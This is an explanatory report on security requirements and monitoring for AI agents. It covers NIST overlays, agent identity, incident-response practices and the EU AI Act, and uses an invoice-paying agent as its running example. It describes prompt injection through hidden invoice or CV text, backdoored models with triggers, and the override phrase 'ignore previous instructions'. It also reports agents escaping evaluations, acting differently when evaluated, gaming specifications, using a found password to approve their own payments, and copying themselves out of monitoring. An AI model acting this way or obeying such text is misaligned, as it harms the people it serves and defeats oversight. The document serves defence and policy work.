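# Security standards and runtime monitoring requirements for AI agents

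## AI agents, the attacks on them, and the kinds of rule that apply

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents send messages, run code and pay bills, often with little human supervision. An error or a successful attack can therefore do direct damage, such as moving money out of an account or sending confidential files to a stranger. Since 2025, governments and standards bodies have been working out security requirements for agents, but specialists disagree about what form these should take. Some think an independent body can test and certify an agent much as it would other software. Others reply that an agent changes too much with its model, tools and setting for one certificate to cover it. A third group puts less emphasis on approving agents beforehand and more on using separate software to limit what they can do while they run.

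### The parts of an agent

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for evidence on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as one with at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. NIST limited its questions to agents that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

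The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that continues the text it is given. On its own it can only produce text. The scaffold is ordinary software that turns some of this text into action. It gives the model standing instructions, the user's task and a list of available tools, then runs whichever tool the model's output names. Tools range from web searches to bank transfers. Many agents also have a memory and credentials. The memory consists of stored notes that the scaffold later feeds back to the model. The credentials are the passwords and access keys that the tools use to log in to other systems.

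An imaginary company's accounts department has given an agent three tools, one to read the department's email, one to look up suppliers in the company's records, and one to send payments. An employee types "Pay this week's invoices." The scaffold combines that sentence with the standing instructions and a description of the tools, and feeds the text to the model. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request for a single action, in this case to search the mailbox for invoices that arrived since Monday. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model uses the longer text to produce the next call. Later calls open an attachment, look up the supplier, and give an amount and an account number to the payment tool, which sends the money with the company's banking credentials. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of a tool call. Paying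 ten invoices might take forty calls, and the employee sees none of them unless the designer has added an approval step.

### Prompt injection

Suppose one of those invoices comes from a fraudster posing as a regular supplier. A line of white text on a white background says that the supplier has changed banks, the company's records are out of date, and payment must go to a new account. An employee who opens the file sees an ordinary bill, but the email tool extracts all the text, including the hidden line, and the scaffold adds it to the model's input. If the model follows the hidden line, its next payment call will contain the fraudster's account number. Looking up the supplier's record may not help, because the hidden text gives the model a reason to disregard it.

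This is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the agent's own interface. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the agent and plants the text in something it will read, as the fraudster did. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. NIST also calls the indirect form "agent hijacking" and says the text may be placed in emails, websites and code repositories. A hijacked agent might do far more damage than misdirecting a payment, such as sending out its user's private data or downloading and running malicious code.

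An attacker can also compromise the model before it is deployed. Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. A backdoor is hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model, usually so that it appears only in response to a certain trigger. An invoice agent with a backdoored model could pay every bill correctly for a year, then misdirect the payment for a bill that contains the trigger phrase.

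### Harm with no attacker

The agent can also lose the company's money when every invoice is genuine. A supplier sends a bill, then a reminder with the same bill attached under a new file name, and the agent pays both. Or the employee asks the agent to clear the list of overdue invoices, meaning that it should sort them out, and it pays several on which the company was withholding payment because the goods arrived broken. In both cases the tool calls and credentials are valid, and a filter for malicious text would not catch the mistake because there is no malicious text.

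According to NIST, one risk specific to agents is that even an uncompromised model may behave in ways that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Its example is specification gaming, where a system meets its goal as written but defeats the purpose. An agent told to clear a list of overdue bills, for instance, can do so by paying every bill on it. NIST doesn't estimate how common such failures are, but their inclusion in the notice matters because a security requirement that covers only threats from outsiders would miss them.

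### What sets agents apart from ordinary software

Much of an agent is ordinary software with ordinary weaknesses. A flaw in how the payment tool checks passwords, for example, can be repaired the same way as in any other software. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's request broadly agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The principles need adapting because of the model and the power the scaffold gives it.

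A conventional payment program does the same thing each time it starts from the same input and state, but a language model often does not. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, notes that behaviour under the same input conditions may differ subtly or even vastly. This makes a clean test result harder to interpret. Suppose an agent misdirects one payment in a thousand, at random. A test on 100 invoices will show no error about nine times in ten, but a company that pays 20,000 invoices a year should expect around twenty wrong payments.

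Instructions and data also reach the model in the same stream of text. SQL injection is a similar, older problem. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and careless websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could take control of the database. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way, because a model has no separate channel for data and simply predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by labelling the untrusted parts or training the model to give priority to its proper instructions. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" does little,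 since an attacker can keep rewording them. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. This argument is based on how present models work, and a different design could overturn it.

The agent also has delegated authority to move the company's money, which the fraudster lacks. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. David C quotes one remedy from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It limits the agent's privileges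 to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an agent reading a stranger's email would have no payment tool. The rule is simple, but the accounts department wanted an agent that reads strangers' invoices and pays them, so the designer would have to separate the reading from the paying and decide what may pass between the two.

### NIST's change of terms

The vocabulary of US documents on these subjects changed in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Super intelligence*, NIST's main web page on the topic, cites the order and states that NIST is updating its communications to match.

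*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order gives SI the meaning that US law already gives to AI, and that it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. An "SI agent" in a NIST document is therefore an AI agent, and the invoice agent would count as one. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still using "AI" in December.

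NIST's AI centre evaluates AI systems for security risks, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change the Department of Commerce announced in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Documents from October 2026 onwards use the name CAISSI, which NIST spells out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

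According to a notice in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" until October 20, 2026. NIST is leaving its older documents as they were, so both "AI" and "super intelligence" will stay in use. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, the safeguards an organisation can apply to its computer systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents that work together.

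### Guidelines, standards, laws and certificates

The documents relevant to agents differ a good deal in how binding they are, though people often call them all "standards". NIST, for example, only asked questions in its January notice and set no rules. The table lists the main documents.

| Instrument | What it is | Who issues it or carries it out | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Advice on good practice | Government agencies, industry groups | No, unless a law or contract adopts it |
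| Technical standard | Agreed requirements or methods, usually precise enough to check | Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or Europe's ETSI | No, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| Law | Duties with penalties behind them | Legislatures, and regulators to whom they give the power | Yes |
| Conformity assessment | The checking that a product meets legal or standard requirements | The maker or a third party, depending on the rule | Only where a law or contract demands it |
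| Certification | A statement that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard | An independent certification body | Only where a law or contract demands it |

NIST describes its planned overlays as guidelines. The advice in David C's article follows the headings of a technical standard, ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The European Union's AI Act is a law. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* notes that the Act creates binding duties to monitor AI systems once they are on the market, but that NIST's study of monitoring found no validated methods or agreed metrics for doing so.

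The instruments also work together. A law can state a broad duty and leave the detail to a technical standard, and a bank can refuse to buy an invoice agent that has no certificate. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Separate certification bodies, many of them private companies, issue the certificates, and in most countries an accreditation body checks that the certifiers are competent.

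A buyer needs to know what a certificate covers. A certificate for the organisation may establish that the agent's maker trains its staff, keeps records and responds to incidents, but a company can do all of this and still have an agent that pays a fraudster. A certificate for the product is more relevant to the buyer, but it applies only to the version the certifier examined, with the tools and settings it had at the time.

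### Testing before release, and monitoring afterwards

What a check on an agent can prevent depends on when it happens. Testing before release takes place in a controlled setting. AgentDojo, a widely known test of this kind, gives agents realistic tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data that their tools return. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains that the test measures both whether the agent does its job and whether it withstands the attack. Both scores are necessary because an agent that refuses to open any invoice would be safe from hidden text but unable to do its job. A comparable test for the accounts department would mix doctored invoices with genuine ones and send the payments to a dummy bank.

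Real suppliers will still send things that no tester thought of. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. Their remedy is post-deployment monitoring, which they define as any type of measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is in at least partial working operation. Security is only one of the six purposes they list for it, alongside matters such as reliable service and compliance with regulations. Under this definition, the company's accountants are doing post-deployment monitoring if they compare each month's payments with the supplier records. That check would probably uncover the fraud, but only some weeks after the money had gone.

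Runtime monitoring is the narrower practice of watching an agent's actions as they happen, with software that can raise an alarm or step in. A runtime monitor could hold the payment because the account number differs from the one on file. It may also catch an attack in preparation, because attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works. David C therefore recommends logging tool calls and investigating any that fail. An enforcement layer is stricter still, since it checks every tool call against fixed rules and blocks any that break them, whatever text the model has read.

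A requirement to "monitor" an agent could mean any of these things. The monthly reconciliation and the blocked payment would both meet it, but only blocking the payment keeps the money in the account.

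## What United States agencies ask of agent security

Most of what US agencies have published on agent security is advice that private companies don't have to follow. NIST wrote most of it, and NIST's legal powers are narrow. Under the Federal Information Security Management Act, NIST is responsible for setting minimum security requirements for federal information systems, except national security systems (Cichonski, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, 2012). An invoice agent in a federal department could therefore be subject to a binding NIST requirement, while the same agent in a private company would be subject to it only if a contract or another regulator imposed it.

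In February 2026, NIST's AI centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a programme of work that contains no requirements. Under it, NIST encourages industry to write standards for agents, supports open protocols for connecting agents to other systems, and researches agent security and identity. The January request for information and the identity project described below both contribute to the initiative.

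### Overlays for the SP 800-53 catalogue

SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand security controls and enhancements (an enhancement is an optional strengthening of a control), and no organisation applies them all. An organisation starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay then adjusts that selection. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the overlay's writers can reword a control to address a particular risk, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

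NIST (2025) opened the project on August 14, 2025, with a concept paper proposing overlays for five uses: generative AI such as chat assistants, predictive AI such as software that scores loan applicants, single agents, groups of agents working together, and the development of AI systems. The overlays "will not be a comprehensive set of controls for securing an enterprise", according to the concept paper, as quoted by Digital Health Insights.

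Three controls from the catalogue give an idea of what an agent overlay would have to do.

Least privilege (AC-06 in the catalogue) means giving each user or program only the access it needs. The accounts department could let the invoice agent read the invoices folder but not the rest of the mailbox. The supplier tool could read records but not change them, since an agent that can edit a supplier's bank details can make a fraudulent payment look correct. These limits would not stop the fraudster in the earlier example, because paying suppliers is the agent's job. Least privilege would block that theft only if the designer restricted the agent to paying the accounts on file.

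The event logging control (AU-02) lets an organisation choose which events its systems record. A company that logged only logins and payments would meet the control but be unable to explain its loss. The bank's records would show only a valid payment. To find the hidden line of white text, an investigator would need a log of each tool call, the text it returned, and the credentials the tool used.

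System monitoring has the label SI-04, where SI stands for "System and Information Integrity". As reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-04 System Monitoring*, the control requires the organisation to monitor for attacks and signs of attacks, but leaves a blank for each organisation to fill in with its monitoring objectives. The control also calls for monitoring at points where the organisation can "track specific types of transactions of interest". For the accounts department, the obvious choice is any first payment to a new account. But the catalogue doesn't tell the company to choose that, and the company could write "repeated failed logins" in the blank and satisfy the control without monitoring those payments. An agent overlay would probably be most useful for filling in this blank.

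SI-04 also does not require real-time monitoring. The catalogue's discussion of the control, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-4 Mappings*, lets organisations monitor audit activity in real time or monitor other things, such as access patterns. The enhancement SI-04(02) adds automated tools for real-time analysis and comes closest to requiring a runtime monitor. Blocking a tool call falls under a different control, access enforcement (AC-03), so the monitoring controls alone would not stop the payment.

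NIST has not yet published an agent overlay, even as a draft. The only part of the series to appear is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. For each control, the outline lists the stage of the system's life at which it applies, any changes to its wording, and the type of attack it addresses. Its examples include least privilege and SI-04(02), and it proposes adding event logging and access enforcement. The text on least privilege covers access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines", which would carry over to agents fairly easily. The outline's two examples of use, software that predicts when machines will fail and software that screens job applicants, would be harder to apply to agents because neither involves a model choosing its own next action.

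The outline schedules an overview first, then volumes on predictive AI, generative AI and developers, and finally one volume on agents, both alone and in groups. NIST planned to issue the first two drafts by the end of June 2026, but the project page, last updated on October 20, still had only the January outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 "pending available resources", but the first drafts are already late, so the agent volume may well take longer.

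Organisations outside government will not have to follow the overlays once they are published. Federal agencies must already use SP 800-53, but under the outline, each organisation can adapt and apply an overlay's controls as needed. The outline also assumes that the organisation has put the whole moderate baseline in place. Many private companies have not, so an overlay would give them only the AI-specific additions to a baseline they lack.

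NIST is preparing a companion document, the Cyber AI Profile, which is also voluntary and applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the profile covers securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and defending against attackers who use AI.

### Agent identity

Least privilege works only if a computer system can tell an agent apart from the people it works for. Often it can't, because employees give agents their own passwords. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security designs with industry, addressed this problem in a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, the NCCoE asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter company systems and act with little supervision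 (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). One respondent, Project Navi LLC, addressed the paper's sections on authorisation, prompt injection, and auditing and non-repudiation, which means having proof of who did something so that they cannot later deny it.

Suppose the bank receives a request from the invoice agent to pay a supplier $4,200. The agent's identity is a unique name tied to the accounts department, so the bank can record that this agent made the payment on the department's behalf. Authentication establishes that the request came from that agent, usually by checking that it holds a secret cryptographic key. Delegated authorisation establishes what the department has allowed the agent to do for it, such as paying suppliers up to $5,000 each until the end of the day.

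The agent's identity, key and authorisation could all be in order when it pays the fraudster, because it is the right agent, using the right key, and the department did allow it to pay invoices. The identity would help investigators distinguish the agent's payments from an employee's afterwards. The authorisation would prevent the theft only if it named the accounts that the agent may pay.

In August 2026, NIST's NCCoE published *Back to the Future*, a post drawing on the public comments. Its main claim is that people deploying agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades correcting. The most obvious mistake is sharing passwords. If an employee gives an agent their own banking login and the agent pays a fraudster, the bank's log will show that the employee made the payment.

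Many services admit any program that presents an API key, a long-lived string of characters that works for whoever holds it. Developers often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs, where a thief or another agent can take them. NIST recommends credentials that expire quickly and work for only one service. It also points to a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a stolen credential is useless on its own.

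The post also warns against giving agents broad access. An agent given a general goal may try many routes to it, and NIST notes that it may use unexpected data or tools and delete entire datasets. Existing standards can limit what an agent may do. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more specific permissions, so the invoice agent could be limited to one supplier's account number and a maximum amount. Specifications still in development would pass such limits down a chain of agents, so that each agent receives no more authority than the one that called it.

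A fourth bad habit is running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's account. The agent can then do anything the employee can, and its actions look like the employee's. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, where they can run code without reaching the rest of the computer.

The post raises concerns about relying on human approval as a safeguard, because an employee who has to approve every tool call will soon click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy. For example, an employee might approve a list of ten payees and amounts once, and the software would restrict the agent to those payments.

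Some commenters on the post thought it didn't go far enough. They argued that an authorisation applies when someone grants it, but the agent may then switch tools, pass work to another agent or find a different path to its goal. Every step could be valid even if the overall result was no longer what the employee wanted. This seems right, at least for agents with varied tasks. A permission that names the payee and amount would prevent most of this problem for the invoice agent, but a software developer can't list in advance every file that a coding agent will need to change.

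In October, the NCCoE followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which sets out principles for building identity systems for agents. The project is still collecting views. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper, and in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST says it will release further resources on a rolling basis, with no fixed comment period. Any resulting practice guide will be voluntary. The standard notice in these guides, such as NIST's (2026) guide on industrial control systems, states that they do not describe mandatory practices or "carry statutory authority".

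### The key practices of October 2026

Overlays and identities limit what an agent can do, but organisations also need to know how to respond when an agent gets past those limits. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) recounts how agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026. In response, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) that October. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that the guidance "may also apply to deployers".

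The document introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator has imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge. These limits can be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one.

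The table applies these definitions to the invoice agent. It supposes that the company requires a manager to approve any payment above $10,000.

| What happens | Who directed it | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to pay a fraudster | The fraudster | Cybersecurity incident |
| A backdoored model misdirects a payment when it reads a trigger phrase | Whoever planted the backdoor | Cybersecurity incident |
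| The agent finds a manager's password and approves its own $15,000 payment to clear its list | Nobody | SI control incident |
| The agent tries the password, but the system rejects it | Nobody | Near-miss |
| The agent pays the same bill twice | Nobody | Probably neither, since it broke no limit |

The word "uninstructed" excludes prompt injection from the new term, control incident. A footnote explains that an action resulting from an adversarial injection counts as instructed, by the attacker, and so is not "the primary cause" of a control incident. The same applies to a deliberately backdoored model. The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without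 instructions.

The distinction between injections and control incidents helps a company decide what to fix. After an injection, the company needs to find the attacker's text and close off the route it took. A control incident has no attacker, so the company has to work out whether the agent would do the same thing again with clean input. The two can look identical when the alarm goes off. A payment to an unknown account might come from hidden text or from the model's own mistake, and the company can tell which only by checking the log of what the model read.

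The ten practices fall into five stages. The first stage, preparation, has two practices, one on technical controls and the other on people and procedures. For technical controls, the agencies recommend least privilege, clear instructions on the limits of the task, and a strict list of the network addresses an agent may reach, with all permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway. They also advise limiting communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, running agents on infrastructure that the organisation uses once and discards. Because agents have become so capable, the agencies say designers should expect them to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An organisation's own agent is therefore likely to find a password forgotten in a shared folder, which would ordinarily be a risk only if an intruder got in.

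The second practice, which concerns staff, is that an organisation should decide in advance what counts as an incident and how to rate its severity, run drills, work with independent auditors, and give outsiders a way to report that an agent has affected them. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work, so for now two laboratories could rate the same event differently.

The detection stage starts with the third practice, monitoring for unexpected activity. "Unexpected" is broader than "malicious", so this monitoring can also catch harm that no attacker caused. To apply this test, the organisation must first write down what it expects, and several of the preparatory steps supply this. If the invoice agent may reach only the mail server, the supplier database and the bank, an attempt to connect anywhere else is unexpected. Judging a payment is harder, because a new account number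 might mean fraud or just that the supplier has changed banks.

The fourth practice is to validate and secure the monitors. If a monitor raises no alarms, either nothing has gone wrong or the monitor doesn't work. The accounts department could test its monitor by submitting a fake invoice with an unknown account number, routing the payment to a dummy bank, and timing how long the alarm takes. Securing the monitor means keeping it and its records out of the agent's reach, since an agent that can find a manager's password might also find the one that switches off logging. Another gap, mentioned in the preparatory controls, is that an agent might copy its model or run a copy somewhere unmonitored, and a monitor on the original would show nothing unusual.

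In the response stage, the fifth practice is to collect, keep and analyse evidence. This is harder with agents because the model may behave differently on a second run with the same input, so an investigator can't count on reproducing the event. If the organisation discards an agent's infrastructure after each use, as the agencies advise, it also loses any records stored there. The invoice agent's log therefore has to go to separate storage while the agent is running. It should include the full text that the model read, because without it the company could not tell an injection from a control incident.

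The sixth practice, mitigating and shutting down undesired activity, depends on mechanisms the organisation has built beforehand. The preparatory controls call for ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent, and for a written policy that software can enforce automatically in defined scenarios. For the accounts department, blocking might mean refusing one payment. Containing the agent could mean cancelling its banking credentials while it continues to read email, and terminating it would mean stopping the program. Even terminating the agent doesn't cancel payments already scheduled at the bank, and it may leave helper agents running with their own credentials. Automation matters because an agent could send all ten payments before anyone had read the alert about the first.

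The seventh practice, the only one for recovery, is to verify and strengthen the agent's containment before letting it resume work. The last three, on reporting, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Even notifying the government is voluntary under this document, though laws may require a report when, for example, someone has stolen personal data.

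Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". NIST's document does make some provision for outsiders, through the channel for incoming reports and the eighth practice. But it is written for the organisation running the agent. A company whose network the agent has entered must rely on that organisation to notice, keep the evidence and make contact, which a voluntary document can't guarantee.

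NIST may go further and update its general incident response guidelines. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on an event in May with more than 400 participants, lists that update as an area for future work, along with monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between model developers and users.

### The draft attack taxonomy and risk framework

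On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Its five authors are from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK's AI Security Institute. It classifies attacks by when they occur in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. According to NIST's announcement (NIST, 2026), this edition concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. Comments are open until December 18.

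This taxonomy is not binding, but it is likely to influence the overlays. NIST's method for writing an overlay begins by matching each attack in the taxonomy's previous edition to controls in SP 800-53, and each control in the January outline has a space for the attack it addresses. To do the same, the writers of the agent volume will need a settled list of attacks on agents. Any such list would include prompt injection but not an agent mistakenly paying a bill twice, so an overlay based only on the taxonomy would miss that failure.

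On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. It succeeds the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 of 2023 and uses the same headings of govern, map, measure and manage. In the accounts department, governing would include naming someone responsible for the agent. Mapping would mean identifying where it could do harm, measuring would mean testing how often it pays the wrong account, and managing would mean deciding what to do about the result. The framework is voluntary and more general than SP 800-53. It can help a company decide that misdirected payments deserve attention, but the company would use a security control to prevent them.

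### Guidance for bank examiners

If the invoice agent worked for a national bank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) would supervise its employer. In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examiners to use when they review a bank's AI systems, including those that make payments. OCC (2026) gives more weight to the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse than to its technical sophistication, so a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible damage grows. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

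The invoice agent would rank fairly high by that measure, since it moves money and the employee sees none of its calls. An examiner might ask what the bank permits it to do, who monitors it, and how the bank would contain a failure and keep paying its suppliers. The examiner might also want evidence that the controls still work.

Most of the framework's recommendations use "may" or "could". Under it, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. Still, a bank has more reason to follow the framework than NIST's voluntary guidance, because the examiners who use it can criticise the bank's risk management and the OCC can order a bank to correct unsafe practices.

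### Access to models before release

The strongest federal action of 2026 was a June executive order concerning the models inside agents. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, based on the government's actions that summer. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers who saw this may reasonably doubt that cooperation is optional.

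"Licensing" is an imperfect word for this arrangement, which appears to lack the published criteria and appealable decisions that a licensing system normally has. Their absence doesn't make the arrangement weaker, because a developer facing unwritten criteria has less idea of what will satisfy the government and may do more than a written rule would have required. Lawfare's reading of whether the framework binds anyone seems closer to the truth than the text of the order, at least for the few companies with the most advanced models.

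The effects also reach businesses that have no dealings with the government. An accounts department whose agent ran on one of the withdrawn models would have had to switch to another model for nearly three weeks, and its earlier security tests would not have covered the replacement. Officials would not disclose details of the government's framework for testing models, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026), so a company building an agent cannot tell whether the tests cover misuse of tools such as its payment system.

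## What the European Union and other governments ask

The main binding law on AI agents is the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Most of its duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems and sell them or put them to use under their own name, and on deployers, which use AI systems in their work. The company with the invoice agent is a deployer, and it is also a provider if its own programmers built the agent.

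The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considers the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models "sufficient to cover AI agents", though it describes its thinking as preliminary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, was a little vaguer in April 2026, describing agents as "mainly" general-purpose AI systems, according to Bertuzzi's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026) argues that lawmakers didn't have agents in mind when they wrote the Act, and that it has gaps in areas such as misuse and oversight. Both views can be right, because the definitions cover agents but many of the duties assume a system that produces an answer for a person to act on.

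### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act's detailed security duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, that needs a third-party check. It can also be high-risk because it is used for one of the specific purposes listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services.

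Paying a company's bills is not among those uses, so the invoice agent is not high-risk, however much money it handles. The Act sets almost no requirements for such systems, which were estimated to make up 85% of all AI systems when the Commission was preparing its proposal. The Act classifies systems mainly by field of use, while the US bank examiners' framework would rank the same agent fairly high because its ranking depends on how much damage an agent could do.

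Suppose the company also has its agent read job applications and rank the candidates. Recruitment is on the list, so the agent is now high-risk. Changing the agent's purpose also makes the company its provider in law, even if it bought the agent from someone else. The attack is much the same, except that the hidden line is now in a CV, as in David C's example.

The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that files CVs by date would probably qualify. The exemption never covers profiling of people, so it would not apply to an agent that builds a profile of each candidate.

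### The new dates

These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in the technical standards and in the national bodies that assess products. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the fields listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products.

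It will therefore be nearly a year before the Act requires the recruitment agent to keep a log. An agent already on the market by then can stay outside the high-risk rules until its maker changes it significantly, which may happen soon if the maker keeps replacing the underlying model.

### What a high-risk agent will have to do

A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these records must help people identify risky situations, help the provider monitor the system after sale and let the deployer monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act lists what the log must contain at a minimum, including the start and end of each use. It gives no such list for other systems, so it doesn't directly specify whether an agent must record every tool call.

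A log of only candidates' scores would not show the hidden line in a CV, just as a log of only payments would not show the one in an invoice. It seems that such a log would not serve the Act's purpose of identifying risks, but a provider could dispute that reading until a standard settles the question.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if another law requires it. A rejected candidate who complains after eight months might find that the company has deleted the logs.

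The Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Deployers must assign oversight to people with suitable training and the authority to act.

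Human oversight works well enough when an agent only ranks job candidates, because a recruiter can read the list and reject it. It works less well if the agent also emails the rejected candidates, because the emails may go out before anyone has seen the ranking. The EU AI Act requires oversight to match the system's risk and autonomy, which gives a regulator grounds to ask for human approval of some actions, although the Act doesn't require a person to approve each one in advance.

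The cybersecurity article requires an "appropriate" level of protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, output or performance. It names data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but the hidden line in the CV fits the second description. A provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks where appropriate, so a single successful injection would not automatically prove a breach of the law. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be fixed completely, providers might be unable to meet a rule that required them to stop every attack.

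A provider can also meet these security requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. The July amendments repeat an existing rule that a high-risk system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers products that aren't on the high-risk list, so from December 2027 its main duties could apply to an invoice agent sold as a software product, though not to one that a company builds only for itself.

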